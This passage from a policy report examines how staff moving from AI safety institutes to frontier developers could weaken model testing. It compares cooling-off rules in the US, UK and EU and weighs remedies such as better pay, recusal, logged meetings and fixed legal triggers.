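| Officials' discretion | Detailed rules on contracts and accounts | No agreed standard for how much testing is enough |
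| Visibility of leniency | Public contract prices, and later corrections to accounts | Mostly unpublished results, and missed dangers that may stay hidden |
| Possible harm | Mostly financial | Possibly many deaths |

#### Few companies and few experts

The official in the earlier example could be strict with 95 companies while going easy on the five she hoped to join. A tester at a safety institute can't do this, because nearly every company whose models she tests is a possible employer. She can only show that she is good at finding dangers by finding them in the models of companies she might also want to please. The research on other fields doesn't show which motive would be stronger.

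The small number of companies also makes the effect hard to measure. Emery and Faccio could average over thousands of appointments. If OpenAI got easier terms after hiring one tester, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the tester, a different model or a change in White House policy.

Because experts are scarce, departures do more harm than these studies suggest. Emery and Faccio measured what companies gained and what the government paid, but not what agencies lost when their staff left. That omission may be minor for a department with thousands of staff, but it is major for a safety institute, since losing two testers did more damage in the worked negotiation than losing two weeks.

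On the other hand, people with such scarce skills don't need to do favours to get a job. A good tester can probably expect offers from several developers, including some whose models she has criticised. This weakens the motive for a quid pro quo, but she can still take her knowledge of the institute's tests with her.

Scarcity of staff also makes it harder to avoid conflicts of interest when an institute hires from industry. An SEC accountant had only a 3% chance of reviewing a company that her former firm audited in her first year, because the agency had plenty of other people to do it. By her second year, the chance was 25%. If a safety institute had four biology testers and three of them used to work for the same developer, keeping those three away from their former employer's models would leave one person to do all the biology testing on those models.

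#### Discretion and hidden leniency

Companies that employed officials who had recently left government obtained more price increases on fixed-price contracts, even though these contracts seem to give officials little discretion to be generous. Officials at a safety institute have much more discretion because AI testing has no agreed standard. However, they often don't make the final decision on whether to restrict a model, so a developer that hires a former tester may gain more influence over the tests than over that decision.

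SEC teams that checked company accounts caught fewer errors when they included a connected reviewer, even though Cox and Thomas describe the agency's work as highly collaborative, with review at several levels. Teamwork might therefore not be enough to protect a safety institute from one lenient tester. A colleague or supervisor can correct a poor answer but may not notice that nobody asked the right question. If a former employee of a developer trusted its methods and didn't suggest an extra test, the institute could miss a problem without anyone hiding a finding.

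Kubic and colleagues could detect this only because companies later corrected their accounts. Safety testing has no regular equivalent of these corrections. If testers miss a dangerous ability, it may come to light when somebody uses it, or not at all. As a substitute, two institutes could test the same model independently and compare their results. The developers' system cards allow only a crude version of this comparison.

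#### The size of the harm

The extra $27.5 billion that Emery and Faccio estimate is a large sum, but the government could afford it spread over 19 years. A small loss of rigour could do far more harm if it let a catastrophe happen.

The table illustrates the difference using the earlier worked example on delay, in which a safe release was worth 100 and the test caught 80% of dangerous models. If a connected tester made the test 30% less likely to catch a dangerous model, as in the 2024 version of the accounting study, the test would catch 56%. Nobody knows whether the effect on AI testing would be close to this size, so the table shows only what would follow if it were.

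| Chance that the model is dangerous | Wait and test, 80% caught | Wait and test, 56% caught | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 70.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | −8 | 0 |

At a 2% chance of danger, the weaker test loses 9.6, almost as much as the whole delay loses (10). At 10%, waiting for the test becomes worse than never releasing the model. But officials who didn't know that the test had become weaker would still expect a value of 40, and would let the developer release any model that passed.

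## Rules on job moves and other remedies

Governments could try to prevent these losses by stopping officials from joining the companies they oversee, but few do. Most impose a cooling-off period after officials leave office, during which they may not take certain jobs or lobby former colleagues. These rules restrict lobbying much more than what former officials can tell a new employer.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a safety institute tests whether a developer's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She knows the institute's unpublished tests and has seen the results for rival models, but she isn't a senior manager. She resigns, and a month later she joins the developer to prepare its models for government testing.

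### The evaluator in the United States

The main American law on job moves is section 207 of the federal criminal code. Its seven restrictions limit only what a former official may do for a new employer, and none of them stops anyone from taking a job, according to the government's ethics page *18 U.S.C. § 207*. The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes the restricted activities as "representational", which means lobbying or otherwise trying to influence current officials on someone's behalf.

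The evaluator can therefore start work after a month, and section 207 does not require her to ask permission or announce the move. But she may never represent the developer to the government on a "particular matter" involving identified parties if she worked on it personally and substantially as an official. The ban covers any communication or appearance made "with the intent to influence" an official (OpenJurist, *18 USC 207*). For example, she could not phone her old colleagues to argue that her own test had exaggerated the danger.

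This lifetime ban may not last long in practice. If each round of testing counts as a separate matter, a former evaluator could argue about the developer's next model as soon as it was ready. If the matter is the whole testing agreement between the government and the developer, the ban would cover later models too. Officials above a salary threshold are also barred for one year from lobbying their former department about anything, but an ordinary evaluator may earn too little for that to apply.

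Section 207 does not stop her from advising the developer behind the scenes. She can explain how the testers think, suggest which official to approach and draft the arguments that a colleague will present, though other laws still protect classified information. Section 207 also exempts former officials who contact the government solely to provide scientific or technological information, if they follow a procedure the agency accepts, so she might be able to discuss the developer's test results with her former team.

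Presidents have sometimes added stricter ethics pledges for political appointees. President Biden's January 2021 pledge barred senior appointees, for a year, from helping others with lobbying they could not do themselves. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025 and did not replace it at the time. Biden's pledge would have limited some behind-the-scenes work by a director of the testing centre, but not by a career evaluator.

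### The evaluator in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the evaluator would need her department's approval before accepting or announcing the job. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* normally apply to officials below the senior grades for one year after they leave, and to senior officials for two. The rules also cover people on fixed-term contracts and secondments, so a short stay at the UK AI Security Institute would not exempt her. She would have to apply because she had official dealings with the developer in her last two years and because she saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors, though either reason would be enough.

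The department can make the evaluator wait or attach conditions that last up to two years from her last day. It could, for example, bar her from helping the developer prepare for government tests. According to Cabinet Office guidance, officials are not expected to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility. The evaluator could reply that her institute has no regulatory powers. The department may still advise against the job if she has seen sensitive information that no condition or delay would make safe. Returning to an earlier career in industry would count in her favour.

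If she gets approval, she may use her skills and experience but not "privileged information", meaning official information the government has not published. This distinction is hard to apply to a tester. A list of test questions is clearly privileged, but her sense of which weaknesses the institute looks for is partly skill and partly knowledge from unpublished work. The department must tell the developer about any conditions. It publishes decisions only for senior grades, so the public might never learn of the move.

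A gap of a month between leaving government and starting a new job would not be unusual. Liam Wilkinson, head of AI incubation at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), left on 31 March 2026 and joined the Tony Blair Institute 13 days later, according to DSIT's *business appointment rules advice 2026* (2026). DSIT's *business appointment rules advice, January 2023 to September 2024* records that Blake Bower, the department's digital economy director, became IBM's director of government and regulatory affairs the day after he left. DSIT founded the AI Security Institute, but the government has since scrapped the department, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

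#### Ministers and senior officials

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on job moves by ministers and the most senior officials until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission (ACOBA, 2025).

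The evaluator would hardly notice the change. Gisela Stuart, head of the Civil Service Commission, notes in *Advising on exits* (2025) that departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. But the commission has begun to audit how they do it, according to its *Advising on exits* (2026).

ACOBA's decisions on Rishi Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith show how much a former official can do under a lobbying ban. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, or starting contact with it on the company's behalf, for two years after he left office. He could still advise Anthropic's leaders on strategy, economics and geopolitics if this did not conflict with his time as prime minister. He compared the role to an internal think tank.

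Booth-Smith's conditions were stricter in some ways. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his appointment barred him from any dealings with the British government on Anthropic's behalf, and from advising on policies he had worked on in Downing Street. He could still help the company develop its own policies and meet new organisations in Europe.

ACOBA thought neither Sunak's job nor Booth-Smith's looked like a reward for past favours. Sunak had met Anthropic only in groups, and Booth-Smith had attended one meeting as an observer and later applied for an advertised post. An evaluator who had judged a developer's model would find it harder to show that a job with that developer was not a reward.

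Both men left government in July 2024, so their two-year bans ended in July 2026. Separate parliamentary rules still forbid paid lobbying by members of either house. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, but outsiders have no obvious way to check whether a former official working at a company is following it.

#### Enforcement and proposed reforms

The British rules have no meaningful sanctions, which the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a government watchdog, criticised in July 2026 (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). Legal experts had concluded that the government could not enforce the rules without criminal penalties. The watchdog recommended exploring sanctions, including some against employers, and publishing a register of serious breaches. Penalties for employers might work better than fines for individuals,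 because a rich developer could easily reimburse an evaluator's fine.

Transparency International UK (2026) lists two tougher proposals that the government's July 2025 reforms did not include. One would allow lobbying bans of up to five years. The other would impose a two-year ban on joining a company for anyone who had significant and direct responsibility for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to it. The second would probably stop the director of a safety institute from joining a developer, but perhaps not an evaluator who ran tests and left the decisions to others.

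Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government urged the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, to act quickly on the watchdog's report. The Civil Service Commission has also been reviewing the rules for civil servants, and its *BARs Policy Review* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the date for the conclusions.

### The evaluator in the European Union

Under Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations, an evaluator who left the EU AI Office would have to report any job she planned to take within two years of leaving, and her institution could forbid it or impose conditions (European Commission, 2022). The article also covers temporary and contract staff (European Economic and Social Committee, 2025).

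The institution can restrict a job that relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020). The evaluator's new job clearly relates to her old one, so the decision would depend on whether it could conflict with those interests. Conditions on the job might forbid her to contact former colleagues or work on her old files, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EU Staff Regulations adopted* (2013) describes. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old institution about matters they were responsible for. The evaluator is too junior for this ban, though the Commission could impose a similar condition on her.

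She would probably get permission. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained of a "staggeringly low rejection rate" in *Epic fail of EU institutions in implementation of conflict of interest rules* (2020). One reason for leniency is that work is a fundamental right in EU law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, says any restriction must therefore be necessary and proportionate. An institution also implicitly approves the job if it doesn't respond within 30 days, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

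| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the job | Not needed | Needed from her department | Institution can forbid the job after she reports it |
| Contact with former colleagues | Lifetime lobbying ban, but only on matters she worked on | Lobbying ban if the department imposes one | Contact ban if the institution imposes one |
| Advice behind the scenes | Allowed, except for protected information | Allowed without privileged information, unless conditions exclude the subject | Allowed subject to duties of discretion and any conditions |
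| What she must disclose | Nothing under section 207 | Details of the new job and her dealings with the developer | Her intention to take the job |

In all three systems, the evaluator could probably help the developer prepare for the tests she used to run. The British and EU rules let officials prevent this by restricting her new duties, but the American law gives them no such power.

### What cooling-off rules achieve

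A cooling-off period might make serving officials stricter by making a future job less valuable to them. Tenekedjieva's study of insurance commissioners and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao's study of federal agencies both suggest that it does, though the federal effect is small.

Some federal officials apparently give up pay to stay below the salary at which restrictions begin, so an agency may struggle to promote its best people. If a safety institute raised salaries to compete with developers, more of its staff would cross that threshold, and some might refuse the raise to avoid the restrictions.

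Restrictions may also affect who applies. In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), the economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared the officials who regulate utilities in different American states. Commissioners in states with laws restricting later employment had less expertise and served shorter terms. These states may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the laws were responsible, but it is what one would expect if experts avoided jobs that limited their later careers.

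The right length for a cooling-off period depends on how quickly the official's knowledge goes out of date. Emery and Faccio's results on contracts support a two-year limit for sales to government. A few months might be enough to protect a particular safety test if the institute replaces it, but not to protect knowledge of the dangers the institute still can't measure.

### The cost to recruitment

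Suppose a safety institute pays a tester $150,000 a year and a developer would pay her $600,000. Over two years at the institute, she gives up $900,000 in pay. A one-year ban on working for developers, with no other income, would cost her another $600,000. Spread over those two years, the ban is equivalent to a pay cut of $300,000 a year, twice her salary.

For someone who stays ten years, the same ban costs only $60,000 per year of service. Cooling-off periods therefore discourage short stays in government, including the "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios wants for American testers, more than long ones.

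Paying people while they wait would reduce what the ban costs them. If the institute continued the tester's salary, the ban would cost her $450,000 instead of $600,000, and the government would pay $150,000 for a year in which she did no testing. The British rules allow such payments, but departments should first try to find the person other work. The developer could also pay her to wait. This would protect the institute's recent information but remove most of the financial pressure that might have made her stricter while in office.

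The Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that legal enforcement could deter talented people from joining the public sector. This matters more for frontier AI than for most government work, because a safety institute can't easily replace a specialist who decides not to apply. Wei and colleagues say that governments must balance limits on job moves against their need for top technical experts.

A narrower, cheaper restriction would let the evaluator join the developer immediately but keep her out of its preparations for government testing until the institute had replaced the tests she knew. She would lose no salary, and the restriction would still protect the most sensitive information. The institute would have to trust the developer to comply, and it would need enough staff to write new tests.

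### Remedies that leave people free to move

Other remedies are meant to limit the harm without stopping anyone from changing jobs. Each works better for some of the three effects of hiring (lost staff, transferred information and changed incentives) than for others.

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay and in-house expertise | Lost staff | Developers can offer more |
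| Published reasons for decisions | Changed incentives | Does not reveal questions that nobody asked |
| Logged meetings | Use of contacts and information in lobbying | Misses advice inside the company |
| Recusal | Changed incentives | Removes scarce experts from important work |
| Independent funding for outside experts | Lost staff | Experts still need access to models |
| Fixed statutory triggers | Transferred information and changed incentives | May go out of date |

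#### Pay and expertise

Wei and colleagues recommend better salaries, working conditions and professional development for regulators. Raising the pay of ten testers by $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. That is a fifth of the American testing centre's 2026 funding, by the higher count, and 15% of the $20 million a year in Representative Obernolte's bill. A smaller pay gap with industry would also give officials less reason to please a future employer.

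The government can't outbid a frontier developer for staff, but it may not need to, because some testers would accept lower pay for work that influences decisions. The American centre could make its jobs more attractive at little cost if the administration let it publish its assessments again. Hiring a larger team would also help, since each departure would then remove a smaller share of the institute's knowledge.

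#### Published reasons and logged meetings

If the institute has to explain its decisions in public, an official who hopes for a job with a developer may find it harder to do that developer a favour. The institute could publish how much testing it asked for, how much it got and why it accepted any shortfall. It would have to withhold some details, because a full account of a bioweapons test could help an attacker or help a developer prepare for the test. Publication would not reveal questions that nobody asked, which were a problem in Kubic and colleagues' accounting study.

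Records of meetings can reveal when a former official uses old contacts. Wingate reports in *'Wholly inadequate' lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says* that Britain's register of lobbyists covers only 4% to 6% of lobbying, partly because it leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. The Ethics and Integrity Commission wants a register of all lobbying, including contact with senior civil servants and special advisers. It would also raise the maximum fine tenfold to £75,000, though a frontier developer could easily pay that.

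Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do enough to limit industry influence. In the invented case, a log would record a call from the evaluator to her old team, but if a colleague made the call using arguments she had written, the log would not show her role.

#### Recusal and conflict reviews

Recusal is most useful before an official leaves. American law already requires officials to stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. When DSIT approved Wilkinson's move to the Tony Blair Institute, it barred him for the rest of his government service from commercial discussions that could involve his future employer. A similar rule would stop the evaluator from testing the developer's model once job talks began, but it would not affect decisions she made earlier while hoping for an offer.

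A small institute loses a lot when an expert has to recuse himself, as Paul Christiano's case shows. Chi Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal is therefore also about staffing. If an institute has only one expert in a field, it may have to choose between accepting a conflict and doing without the expert.

Conflict-of-interest rules depend on officials who can recognise a conflict. One expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices know too little about AI companies and the jobs in them. For example, an ethics officer might assume that an evaluator's new job is harmless because it involves research, not lobbying. Wei and colleagues suggest giving these offices more money and AI-specific training, which would cost far less than matching developers' salaries.

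The Revolving Door Project has campaigned to keep former Biden officials who joined AI companies out of future senior posts. The campaign could discourage ambitious officials from joining a developer or from using old contacts on its behalf, but the government would also lose people who know how developers work.

#### Outside experts

Universities and independent laboratories could replace some of the expertise a safety institute loses and repeat its tests to catch mistakes. Academic researchers often depend on companies for money and computing power, so Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and public computing infrastructure. Evaluators who rely on public money have less reason to please developers.

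Evaluators can't secure access to an unreleased model with money, however. Amodei's 2026 proposal for permanent outside evaluators inside every frontier developer would help, but developers might still choose the evaluators and set their terms. Developers could also hire the evaluators later, which would recreate the revolving door outside government. A public body could reduce both risks by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, if the law also guaranteed them access.

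#### Fixed triggers

Writing a trigger into law leaves officials less to concede to a developer, whether or not they hope to work for it. It also makes inside knowledge of the government's private limits less valuable.

But a fixed rule can miss new dangers, which is one reason Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended starting mainly with broad principles. A developer might also design a model to stay just below a threshold. Fixed rules would also give companies more reason to lobby legislators over the wording, since they could gain less by persuading officials later. LawAI's proposal for California would list specific reportable incidents and let a state office add more, to keep the law up to date.

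A law could instead set a minimum that officials could raise but not lower. If it guaranteed six weeks of testing, for example, officials could still ask for eight or more, but they would need enough expertise to show why the extra time was necessary.
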